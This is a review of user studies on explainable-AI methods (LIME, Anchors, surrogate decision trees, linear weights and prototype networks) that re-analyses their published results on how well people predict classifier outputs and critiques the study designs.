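LIME covers more in five of the nine combinations, and anchors cover more in four. However, a real person couldn't match LIME's performance here, because Ribeiro and colleagues used the test answers to find the right cut-offs, which ranged from 67% to 91%. A person using an anchor doesn't have to guess a cut-off.

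One rule that covers 5% of records helps little in predicting a classifier, so it matters how quickly coverage grows as people see more rules. Ribeiro and colleagues used a procedure that picks rules to cover as many different records as possible. Ten rules chosen this way could cover about half the records. In *Nothing Else Matters*, two rules covered 65% of the Adult data, which suggests that the classifier behaved simply for most people in that dataset.

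### The study with 26 students

The 26 participants in the human study were all taking or had taken a machine learning course. For each table, they first looked at ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations and predicted its output for ten random test records. They then saw one explanation and predicted ten records, then saw a second explanation and predicted ten more. Each participant used anchors for one table and LIME for the other. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know".

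In the next table, precision is the share of the students' answers that matched the classifier, and coverage is the share of items they answered. The times are averages per prediction.

| Explanations seen | Adult: precision | Adult: coverage | Adult: seconds | Recidivism: precision | Recidivism: coverage | Recidivism: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
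| One LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

Students with anchors were rarely wrong and also did well on a separate test with questions about images. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors let people reach high precision with less effort. In the poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors. Many said rules were easier to apply than weights, which they had to combine in their heads.

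These results come from few answers, though. If the students split evenly, about 13 of them used each method on each table, which makes 130 items per round. A coverage of 24.6% is then 32 answers, so the precision of 97.8% on the recidivism data comes from two or three answers per student. Some changes in precision between rounds are also hard to attribute to the explanations. Precision on the recidivism data fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second LIME explanation, and precision on Adult fell from 100% to 87.4% after a second anchor. The students got new records each time, so some sets may have been harder.

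It also isn't clear that students answered only when a rule applied. After seeing one anchor, they answered 43% of the Adult items, but the average anchor in the simulations covered about 10% of Adult records or less. The study may have used unusually broad rules, or the students may also have answered from what they had learned in earlier rounds. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how much the rules they showed covered.

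### Scoring "I don't know" as a coin flip

Hase and Bansal criticize the study for lacking two of the controls described earlier. It didn't balance the test items between the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs, and it let students skip items, which favours "overly niche explanations". In Hase and Bansal's own experiment, Anchors produced no clear improvement.

A rough calculation shows how much the skipping matters. Suppose the students had flipped a coin for every item they skipped, and got half of those right:

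simulation accuracy = precision × coverage + 0.5 × (1 − coverage)

For one anchor on Adult, this is 1.00 × 0.431 + 0.5 × 0.569, or about 72%. The scores below are estimates calculated from the published averages, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not report them.

| Explanations seen | Adult | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 71% |
| One LIME | 66% | 77% |
| One anchor | 72% | 62% |
| Two LIME | 81% | 64% |
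| Two anchors | 73% | 71% |

Anchors no longer lead consistently. After one explanation, they are ahead on Adult and well behind on the recidivism data, but after two they fall behind on Adult and move ahead on the recidivism data. Students with anchors do no better on the recidivism data than they did with no explanation. All the explanations seem to help on Adult, where students began close to chance.

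The simulated users do even worse under this scoring. A user who saw one anchor for the tree-based classifier and flipped a coin for every record it didn't cover would score about 54% on Adult, 52% on recidivism and 64% on the loans. Applying LIME's weights to every record gave 81%, 72% and 80%.

Treating skipped items as coin flips probably underestimates how well students would do with anchors. The students answered only when they were very confident, so they must have skipped many items on which they had some idea of the output and would have guessed right more than half the time. Anchor users skipped the most items, so they would gain the most from these better-than-chance guesses. Multiplying averages is also inexact, because the students who answered most often may have been more or less accurate than the rest.

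A more basic defence of the original scoring is also available, which is that someone who relies on a prediction of what a model will do may be much worse off with a wrong prediction than with none. Without explanations, students answered 80% of the Adult items and got barely more than half of those right. They thought they understood the classifier when they didn't, and a test that requires an answer to every item can't detect that overconfidence.

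How much this helps anchors depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a skipped item earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs five points. From the same published averages, the approximate score per item would be:

| Explanations seen | Adult | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| One LIME | −0.80 | 0.49 |
| One anchor | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Two LIME | 0.31 | −0.40 |
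| Two anchors | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Anchors and LIME still each score higher in two of the four cases, but anchors now beat having no explanation in all four. Their score is never negative, while LIME's is negative twice. These are advantages for a cautious user.

Ribeiro came close to this view in his dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018). In the conference paper, he and his co-authors had presented high precision as essential to understanding a model. The dissertation reports the same experiment but adds that people generally answer more items with LIME, and that the choice between the methods depends on whether precision or coverage matters more.

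Students also predicted faster with anchors, taking 10 to 19 seconds per prediction, compared with 24 to 38 with LIME. Skipping might explain part of the gap, if the averages include skipped items and students skipped quickly. But checking a few conditions is less work than adding up weights, and the students' comments support that.

A later and much larger study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), found that people understood less with Anchors than with most other displays. It showed 438 online participants the outputs of a tree-based classifier trained on five columns of the Adult data and presented as a loan approval system. Each participant saw one of six kinds of explanation. The average comprehension score was 41.2 with LIME, 39.7 and 38.7 with two SHAP charts, and 23.0 with Anchors, the lowest of the six.

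The explanation stayed on screen while participants answered, so this was not a forward simulation test. They were asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". LIME and SHAP display the answers to the last two questions directly. An anchor lists conditions that are jointly sufficient for the output but gives no weight for each one, so participants who saw anchors had to infer those answers from the rule and a few example records.

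## Weights against decision trees for a whole model

LIME and Anchors compute a new explanation for every prediction, and each explanation may hold only for similar inputs. A global surrogate is a simple model that developers train to imitate the whole classifier and then show to people, who can learn this one explanation and apply it to any input. The surrogate is usually either a linear model, which gives every column one fixed weight, or a decision tree, which is a flowchart of tests such as "is alcohol above 11%?".

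### Training an imitation

*Concept Tree* (2019) describes the usual procedure for a tree. Developers train the classifier on the true labels, run it on the data, and train the tree on the classifier's outputs. If the classifier gets a record wrong, the tree learns the wrong answer too, because it is supposed to copy the classifier's mistakes. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate *g* agrees with the classifier *f*:

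fidelity = (1/*N*) × Σ [ 1 if *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), otherwise 0 ]

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN program was already extracting trees from neural networks this way in 1996.

Since the classifier can label any input, developers can also generate new inputs. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a program that generates new records for each branch of the tree, runs the classifier on them, and picks the test that best separates the outputs. The tree still depends on which records the program generates. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one classifier and compared them in pairs, an average of 52% of the tests matched with 2,000 records per branch, and 67% matched with 20,000. Two people who ask for an explanation of the same classifier could therefore get noticeably different trees.

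*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out that a linear model can closely match a complicated classifier in one small region, as LIME is meant to do, but is hard to fit accurately to the whole classifier. Adding branches to a decision tree can bring it closer to the classifier, but makes the tree harder to read.

High fidelity on test records also doesn't guarantee that a tree agrees with the classifier on other inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from agreement on every possible input, and cites a 2020 proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any classifier made of many trees can be converted into a single tree with identical outputs. But people can only use a small tree, and small trees usually disagree with the classifier somewhere. These disagreements matter most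 in counterfactual tasks, because editing a record can produce an input on which nobody has compared the tree with the classifier.

### One wine, two explanations

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared weights with trees on records of wines and mushrooms. The classifiers were small neural networks that used six columns. They were right on 85.0% of wines and 78.2% of mushrooms. The researchers renamed the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about good wine or poisonous mushrooms.

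The study's tutorial includes the wine below. The weights are invented for this example.

| Column | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (%) | 12 | +8 | +96.0 |
| Sulphates | 1.1 | +20 | +22.0 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 18 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Vinegar taint | 0.27 | −40 | −10.8 |
| pH | 3.2 | −5 | −16.0 |
| Chlorides | 0.074 | −50 | −3.7 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −70.0 |
| Total | | | +13.9 |

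A positive total means "Type 2", so that is the prediction.

The tree needs no arithmetic. With cut-offs that students in the study mentioned, the path for this wine is:

1. Alcohol is above 11, so go right.
2. Vinegar taint is below 0.56, so go to the sulphates test.
3. Sulphates are above 0.5, so predict "Type 2".

Now suppose a person has to change one column so that the classifier outputs "Type 1". With the weights, they need to bring the total from 13.9 to below zero. Alcohol has a weight of 8, so they need to lower it by more than 13.9 ÷ 8, or about 1.74. Lowering alcohol from 12% to 10.2% should be enough. With the tree, they can lower sulphates to 0.49.

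Lowering alcohol to 10.2% doesn't change the tree's output. The wine moves to the left branch, where vinegar taint below 0.33 and alcohol above 9.8 lead to "Type 2" again. Lowering sulphates to 0.49 doesn't change the output of the weights, because the total is still +1.7. Each edit changes the output of only one surrogate, and a person can't tell from the explanations which edit would change the classifier's output.

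### Seven strategies from 24 interviews

Before their main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they used weights and trees. Students made ten predictions and ten edits with each kind of explanation, first with it hidden and then with it visible. They learned the classifier's output after each prediction but got no feedback on their edits. The researchers identified seven strategies:

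| Task | Explanation | Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplies the values that matter most by their weights and adds up roughly |
| Predict | Weights | Feature attribution | Skips the multiplication and goes by which values look high or low and which way each column pushes |
| Predict | Tree | Traversal | Follows the path from the top |
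| Edit | Weights | Inverse calculation | Divides the total by one column's weight to find the necessary change |
| Edit | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | Moves an influential column until the output seems likely to change |
| Edit | Tree | Threshold crossing | Moves a value past a cut-off, usually the first or last on the path |
| Edit | Either | Availability | Repeats an edit from an earlier item |

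Approximate calculation failed when the total was near zero, and one student found the exact mathematics "too complicated" in those cases. The wine above would be such a case, since its large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

Students found trees easy to follow when they could see them, but made mistakes when they had to remember them. One compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72, and another sometimes forgot which columns the tree tested. Students who used feature attribution had less to remember. One relied mostly on knowing that a mushroom's width and height affected the prediction in opposite directions. No student managed to use inverse calculation when the weights were hidden.

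The interviews can't show which strategy works best. The experimenters partly guided the students, and for that reason didn't report their scores.

### The main study: predictions

The main study had 340 online participants. Some saw weights, some saw a tree, and a mixed group saw one or the other at random for each explained item. The smaller explanations used three weights or a two-level tree, and the larger ones used six weights or a three-level tree. Size made no significant difference.

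Participants first made 40 predictions, some with the explanation visible and some with it hidden, and learned the classifier's output after each one. Half of the outputs were "Type 1", so guessing would score 50%. The researchers chose items on which the surrogate agreed with the classifier 90% of the time, so a participant who followed the explanation perfectly would score 90%.

Participants predicted the classifier correctly on 78.7% of the mushroom items and 74.8% of the wine items when they could see the tree, and on 63.9% of each when it was hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that trees are harder to recall than to read, and that people can internalize weights more easily.

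The evidence that weights are easy to remember is stronger for wine than for mushrooms. On wine, people who had learned from weights scored 72.3% when the weights were hidden, compared with 63.9% for the tree. On mushrooms, they scored only 65.6% even when they could see the weights, so their score had little room to fall. The researchers suggest that the tree did better on mushrooms partly because those data are less linear and partly because the mushroom tree had two fewer endpoints.

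We can roughly estimate how closely people followed the explanations by using the formula for simulation accuracy with the surrogate's answers in place of the true labels and *r* = 0.9. By that estimate, people who could see the tree agreed with the surrogate on about 86% of mushroom items and 81% of wine items, while people who could see the weights agreed with it on only about 70% of mushroom items. So the low score with weights came partly from people's trouble applying them, and not only from the 10% of items on which the surrogate was wrong.

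The scores come from the roughly half of recruits who could already read the explanations, because another 300 people failed the comprehension questions and didn't take part. Every group also saw explanations, so the study can compare weights with trees but can't show that either is better than feedback alone. Participants scored 63.9% with the tree hidden, but they had seen the tree on other items and were getting feedback throughout, so this score isn't a baseline without explanations.

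*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) did include a group without explanations. Its 335 participants saw wine, forest and Adult income records with five columns each, and the weights explained single predictions instead of the whole classifier. After ten practice items with feedback, people who had trained with weights did significantly better on items where the explanation was hidden than people who had never seen any explanations. This result is more encouraging than those of the earlier tests with hidden explanations. But the groups with weights also saw them on 18 further items in each session, and signed weights largely reveal the classifier's output. These groups may have done better partly because they effectively had more examples to learn from.

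### The main study: edits

In the second half of *Rules or Weights?*, participants saw a record with the classifier's output and moved one slider to try to change it. They did this for 40 items without feedback. An edit counted as successful only if it changed the classifier's output, regardless of what the surrogate predicted.

On the wine data, people given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people given the tree 26.8%. On the mushroom data, the groups did not differ significantly.

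The two wine scores shouldn't be judged against a chance level of 50%. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, people chose between two possible outputs for an edit somebody else had made, so guessing would be right about half the time. In the wine task, participants had to find a successful edit themselves among six columns and many possible values. The success rate from moving sliders at random depends on how many single-column edits change the output. The researchers don't report that rate, and it could be far below 50%.

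For the same reason, the lower scores on edits aren't enough to show that Bin Rawshan and colleagues are right to claim that counterfactual reasoning is harder than forward simulation. The edits also always came after the predictions, when people may have been tired. The interviews do support the claim, since students found it difficult to work backwards from a total.

The instructions may also have made success less likely. Participants had to change the value "just enough" to get the opposite prediction, so anyone who followed the instructions would stop just past the surrogate's dividing line, which might not be far enough to cross the classifier's. The 90% agreement applied to the original records, not the edited ones. People with trees made smaller changes than people with weights, probably because a tree gives an exact cut-off to aim for.

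### Simulating the participants

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote CoXAM, a program that imitates a person using an explanation. It has a memory that can fail, a noisy decision process, and a component that chooses among the seven strategies.

The memory stores each weight as one item and each tree test as several: the column, its cut-off, and where each branch leads. Whether the program can recall an item depends on its activation:

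*A* = ln( Σ Δ*t*ⱼ^(−0.5) ) − *m* + noise

Here Δ*t*ⱼ is the time since the item's *j*-th use, and *m* is the number of ways the item fails to match what the program is searching for. An item with one use, 4 seconds ago, has an activation of ln 0.5, or −0.69, before noise. Another use 25 seconds ago raises it to −0.36. If the activation is below a threshold, recall fails.

This helps explain why hiding the tree hurts people's predictions more than hiding the weights. Following three tests from memory takes about ten successful recalls, including the label at the end. If each recall worked 95% of the time, a person would get the whole path right only about 60% of the time. Someone who forgets one of six weights can still use the other five. People can also confuse two tests in a tree when both use the same column, as happens with alcohol in the wine tree.

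The program chooses a strategy by its value:

value = probability of success − γ × expected time

where γ is the cost of a second. On wine with the explanation visible, simulated users who followed the tree were right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds, while those who used feature attribution were right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds. At these averages, the tree has the higher value if a second costs more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. In the mixed group, the program did mostly prefer the tree. But the times are largely assumptions, such as one second to read a number and two to do a calculation. The experiment didn't establish that people prefer trees because they are faster.

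Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the program to each participant's answers, then had it generate new answers. Across the 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility, its average accuracy on predictions correlated 0.91 with people's, with a typical error of 1.8 points. For edits, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. These results show that memory limits and a few strategies are enough to produce accuracy like the participants'. They are weaker evidence that people reasoned this way, because the researchers had fitted the program to the same participants.

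The accuracy of each strategy comes from the simulation as well. Nobody recorded which strategy participants used in the main study. The following figures are for simulated edits to wine records with the explanation visible:

| Simulated strategy | Changes the classifier's output | Changes the surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse calculation | 47.3% | 57.0% |
| Inverse feature attribution | 50.3% | 55.8% |
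| Threshold crossing | 33.2% | 61.3% |
| Repeating an earlier edit | 20.9% | 31.4% |

Threshold crossing changed the tree's output more often than any other strategy changed the output of its surrogate, but it often failed to change the classifier's output. If real participants behaved similarly, many of them understood the tree and failed because the tree was wrong about the edited wine. Based on an estimate from the simulation, about 43% of the tree group's edits repeated an earlier one, which would be another reason for their low score.

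The researchers present CoXAM as a way to form hypotheses that studies with real users would have to test. One such hypothesis is that people would do better, as the simulated users did, if they pushed their edits further past the surrogate's cut-off.

### When people can see the model itself

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues showed people the entire model instead of an imitation of it. They asked them to work out its output by hand with the model in view, so participants didn't have to remember it. Of 1,000 online participants, the study analysed responses from the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

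Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that turns its total into a probability) and a neural network with three hidden units. The data were artificial, with two to five columns named *a* to *e*, so participants couldn't rely on general knowledge. For the logistic regression and the neural network, they filled in the result of each multiplication and addition.

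Participants first worked out the output for one input. The researchers then changed one of its values and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for redoing them. Half of the changes altered the output, so guessing would score 50% on both questions.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
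| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did clearly better with the tree on both questions. The network's 54% accuracy on changed inputs was the only result statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But accuracy with trees fell as the number of steps on the path increased.

The format put logistic regression at a disadvantage. After adding up the weighted values, participants had to compute 1 ÷ (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result was above 0.5. This step was unnecessary, because the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is positive. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants only for the sign of the total, and showing the tree still beat showing the weights by 13 points on the mushroom data. That is about the same as the gap between the tree and logistic regression on original inputs in the study that used the full formula.

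The two studies had different results for edits. With Slack and colleagues' tree, people did as well on changed inputs as on original ones, while the wine tree produced the lowest success rate in the 2026 study. Slack and colleagues gave people the edits, whereas the 2026 study asked people to find them. Slack and colleagues' tree was also the classifier itself, so anyone who followed the right path would get the right output. The wine tree only approximated the classifier, so a person could follow it correctly and still be wrong about the classifier's output.

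## Prototypes and similar examples

An example-based explanation shows people one or more cases and leaves them to make the comparison, whereas weights, rules and trees describe a classifier in general terms. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, point out that skilled firefighters similarly match a new fire to a typical one and do what usually works for that kind of fire.

Some classifiers store typical cases, or prototypes, and classify each new input by its similarity to them, so the prototype that people see is part of the calculation. For any other classifier, developers can search the training data for a similar case to show people. The classifier doesn't look that case up when it produces an output, and the case may resemble the input in ways that have no effect on the output. Developers can also pick a few cases to summarize a whole class or group.

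Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that a prototype of a class can help explain why an input belongs to that class. A similar training case, shown with both the model's output and the true label, can also reveal where the model tends to go wrong.

### A classifier built from prototypes

Hase and Bansal adapted a prototype network from image recognition to movie reviews and income records. They kept the layers of their classifiers that turn an input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and replaced the final layer with a set of prototype vectors. There were 40 prototypes for each class of review and 20 for each income class. The network measures the distance between the input's vector and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity:

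similarity = exp(−distance²)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each class gets the similarity of its closest prototype as its score:

score of class *c* = max exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *p*‖²), over all prototypes *p* of class *c*

Here *g*(*x*) is the input's vector. Suppose a review is 0.5 from the closest "positive" prototype and 1.0 from the closest "negative" one. The positive score is exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, and the negative score is exp(−1), or about 0.37, so the network outputs "positive". The other 78 prototypes don't affect the output for this review.

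Before training, Hase and Bansal placed the prototypes at the centres of clusters in the training data. Training then rewarded correct outputs and pushed inputs away from the prototypes of the wrong class. The trained networks correctly classified 80.64% of reviews and 81.90% of income records, slightly fewer than the original classifiers.

In this design, the closest prototype determines the score, so the explanation avoids one weakness of LIME, whose linear model may fit the classifier badly. But the prototype network is a new classifier, and its prototypes don't necessarily explain the one it replaced.

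### Feature scores for one prototype

For each explained input, participants saw the score of the predicted class, the closest prototype, and up to six feature scores. Unlike LIME's weights, the feature scores measure how much a word or column adds to the input's similarity to one prototype.

For text, Hase and Bansal replaced a word's vector with zeros and ran the network again. If the similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.60 without the word "funny", that word's score would be 0.18.

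Tables need a different method, because a person can't have a blank marital status. Hase and Bansal trained a separate model, a logistic regression, to estimate how likely each value of a column is given the rest of the record. They then compared the network's actual result with the average result over those values:

score of column *j* = *f*(*x*) − Σ P(*v* | other columns) × *f*(*x* with *v* in column *j*)

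Take a married man whose record has a similarity of 0.78 to its prototype. The numbers below are invented.

| Marital status | Probability given the other columns | Similarity with this value |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| Never married | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Divorced | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.68, so marital status gets a score of about 0.10.

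This method can hide columns that would change the output if edited. If a record lists "husband", the regression will predict with near certainty that the person is male. The average then hardly differs from the actual result, and sex gets a score near zero even if changing it to "female" would flip the output. Participants saw only scores above a small threshold, so they might not have seen that column, even though a random edit in the counterfactual test could change it.

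### From a similar case to a prediction

To predict an output from a prototype, a person has to work out what the prototype and the explained input have in common, then check whether the new input shares it. They also have to judge whether the new input is closer to a prototype of the other class.

That last judgement is difficult because participants saw only the closest prototype. Suppose an edit moves the review in the earlier example to a distance of 0.9 from the "positive" prototype and 0.8 from the "negative" one. The similarities become 0.44 and 0.53, and the output flips to "negative". A participant who saw only a score of 0.78 and one favourable review could not know how near the other prototype was. An edit may also remove everything the review shared with its prototype without flipping the output, because the review is still close to one of the 39 other "positive" prototypes.

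Hase and Bansal print one item on which the explanation seems to have worked. The model rated the original review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The prototype was a review of a film that "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and the feature scores highlighted "but" and "funny". In all three texts a complaint is followed by a concession, and a reader who notices this would correctly predict that the output stays positive. Among the participants who saw prototypes or LIME, 5 of 6 answers were right, up from 3 of 6 before the explanations.

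The prototype for the "bittersweet film" review was much less useful. It praised a first-time director for handling the sappier parts of a screenplay well, and no word had a feature score high enough to display. The two reviews might share sentimentality, praise for craft, or a generally approving tone. If sentimentality is what matters, changing "bittersweet" to "teary" should make little difference, but that edit changed the output to "negative". Hase and Bansal write that the explanation did not make clear why this prototype was the most similar or what would change the output.

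Forward simulation is also difficult because people have to remember the prototypes and what each had in common with its input. In the 2020 experiment, prototypes improved counterfactual simulation but not forward simulation. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input.

Describing the shared trait in words might help. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to write a short name and description for each prototype, based on the training passages that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. The researchers intend these only as summaries of surface behaviour, so a description could sound right and still miss the trait that determines an output.

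### Sorting recipes by example

People may not need help finding the shared trait when they know the subject well. The method in *The Bayesian Case Model* sorts records into groups without labels. For each group, it picks one real record as the prototype and marks the features that define the group. It assumes that members tend to share the prototype's values on those features and vary freely on the rest. In one setting that Kim and colleagues used, the prototype's value for a defining feature has a weight of 51 and every other value has a weight of 1. If each feature has three possible values, members match the prototype on a defining feature about 96% of the time on average (51 ÷ 53), compared with 33% on other features.

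One group of recipes was defined by beer, chili powder and tomato, and its prototype was a "Generic Chili Recipe". In the human experiment, 24 participants read the ingredients of 16 recipes, without names or instructions, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six groups. For eight of the recipes, participants saw the ingredients of each group's prototype. For the other eight, they saw each group's most typical ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method. The lists were equally long, and half the participants started with prototypes and half with LDA.

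Participants chose the right group 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA, a statistically significant difference. They took about the same time with both, averaging 32 seconds per recipe. Their ratings showed no preference, so they don't seem to have noticed that they did better with prototypes.

Kim and colleagues scored the answers against labels that two people assigned by hand. Those labels exactly matched the groups that both methods chose, so a correct answer about the recipe was also a correct prediction of the program's output. The experiment therefore can't distinguish knowing how the program groups recipes from knowing about food. The representations also stayed on screen, and no group of participants answered without them.

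The prototypes worked even though Kim and colleagues didn't show participants which ingredients were defining, probably because the ingredients in a real recipe belong together and most people can recognize a chili. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) argues that prototype explanations often depend on knowledge that non-experts lack, for instance when a classifier identifies scripts they can't read. It proposes a method that favours examples that are clear and typical of their class over those that are merely closest to the input.

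### Rules and examples for insulin advice

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested directly whether examples help people predict a system. They invented a program that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. It followed a few fixed rules, such as advising a higher dose when the temperature was above 26 °C or the person had slept less than six hours. Six factors affected the advice and three others, including mood, had no effect. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study tests the two styles at their clearest and not the output of any particular method.

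Rule-style explanations stated the cut-off at which the advice would change. Example-style explanations described two past situations, each as similar as possible to the current one. In one, the same advice had proved correct, and in the other, the alternative had. In the paper's illustration, the temperature is 8 degrees and the program advises a lower dose. The same advice was right yesterday, at 7 degrees, but a normal dose was right two months ago, at 31 degrees. From these cases, a person can tell only that the cut-off is somewhere between 8 and 31 degrees.

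The experiment on understanding was a forward simulation test. Its 45 participants, none of them diabetic, saw rules, examples or, in a separate control group, no explanation. They first went through 18 situations with the program's advice. Nobody told them to study the explanations or that a test would follow. They then predicted the advice for 30 new situations, without explanations, and named the factor that had decided it.

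The type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people predicted the advice (p = 0.264). People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the deciding factor than either of the other groups, while people who had seen examples did no better than those without explanations. Rules also made people feel that they understood the program better, but this feeling was unrelated to how well they predicted its advice (correlation −0.007).

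So people could learn which factor mattered and still not predict the output much better. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive, since participants without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The program's advice was also always correct in this experiment, so a participant who worked out the right dose from common sense would match every output. Balancing the items is meant to prevent this problem.

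The short training may also have made the examples less helpful. If the 18 situations were spread evenly over the six factors that mattered, participants saw only about three for each. The researchers accept that people may need longer to infer a cut-off from examples. Several participants also didn't understand why the display highlighted one of the factors. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

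### Propaganda in news sentences

In *ProtoTEx*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) asked people both to do the classifier's task and to predict the classifier's output. They built a prototype network on BART-large, a language model from 2019–2020, to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. The network was as accurate as BART-large.

The network has 20 prototypes, and its output depends on a weighted combination of the distances to all of them. Das and colleagues gave the "no propaganda" class a single prototype because its sentences have little in common except the absence of propaganda. A prototype is a vector, so people see the training sentence closest to it. For each test sentence, participants saw the training sentences for the five prototypes that most influenced the output.

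The 20 test sentences were split evenly between the two classes and between those the network classified correctly and incorrectly. In the task test, people judged whether a sentence contained propaganda. They were right 59% of the time without help and 44% with five random training sentences. With the network's examples, their accuracy depended on whether the network was right. People who saw both the examples and the network's output scored 84% on sentences it had classified correctly and 26% on those it got wrong. When half of the outputs were wrong, people did worse with examples than without help. These scores measure how well people recognize propaganda and how far they follow the network.

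The simulation test asked people to predict the network's output from the five sentences. They could answer with more or less confidence or say that they had no idea. Das and colleagues report 50% correct predictions with the network's examples and 43.3% with random ones, and conclude that the examples help people predict the model. The other answers make that conclusion doubtful:

| Examples shown | Right | Wrong | No idea |
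|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the network | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Random | 43% | 33% | 23% |

People made more predictions, both right and wrong, when they saw the network's examples than when they saw random ones. About 54% of these predictions were right with the network's examples and 56% with random ones. If every "no idea" answer counts as a coin flip, the scores are 54% and 55%. The percentages are consistent with 60 answers per group, in which case the reported advantage comes from four answers.

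Participants predicted the network's output correctly 57% of the time when the network classified the sentence correctly and 43% of the time when it didn't. We would expect this pattern if participants judged the sentence themselves and assumed that the network's output would match their judgment.

The selection of examples may also have misled participants. Only one of the 20 prototypes represents "no propaganda", so at least four of the five examples stood for propaganda prototypes, whatever the output was. A participant who reasonably inferred from these examples that the network had labelled the sentence propaganda would be wrong about half of the test sentences. The examples were faithful to the network's calculation, but people also needed to know how much each prototype counted for or against the output.

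### Examples as help with a decision

Most other experiments with examples show people the model's output and ask them to make the decision themselves. Van der Waa and colleagues did this in their second experiment, with 45 new participants and a version of the insulin program that was right two-thirds of the time. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's decisions about the dose. Both made people follow the program's advice more often than they did without explanations, and the evidence was stronger for examples.

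Chen and colleagues had a more favourable result for similar examples. They asked 26 people to think aloud while judging incomes from a table of personal details, and occupations from short biographies. Feature weights didn't improve decisions and led people to accept more of the model's mistakes. People accepted fewer mistakes when they saw two similar training cases, each with the model's output and the true label, and they did better than either people or the model alone. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and the researchers describe their numerical analysis as exploratory.

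The true labels may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The past situations in the insulin study showed only correct advice, which gives people a reason to trust the program. In Chen and colleagues' study, a similar case could show the model making a mistake, so people could see that it might be wrong again. Knowing this could help in simulation too, because the model gets half the items in a balanced test wrong. But people in the decision study could already see the output and only had to judge whether to accept it.

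More recent work on tabular data has also focused on decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 online participants accept or reject eight loan applications with no help, with a model's output alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation, including examples. They measured accuracy, mental effort and how often people followed the model. They single out counterfactuals as the explanations that improved accuracy. They also describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed a confident but wrong model more often with examples than with feature weights or rules.

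Other recent studies measure which examples people prefer. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), evaluators compared prototypes from two models that classify heart recordings, and preferred those from the model with slightly lower predictive performance. The comparison used only recordings that both models had classified correctly, so it gives little evidence about whether people could anticipate a mistake. The recipe experiment also gives a reason not to infer usefulness from preference, since people did almost 15 points better with prototypes but didn't like them more.

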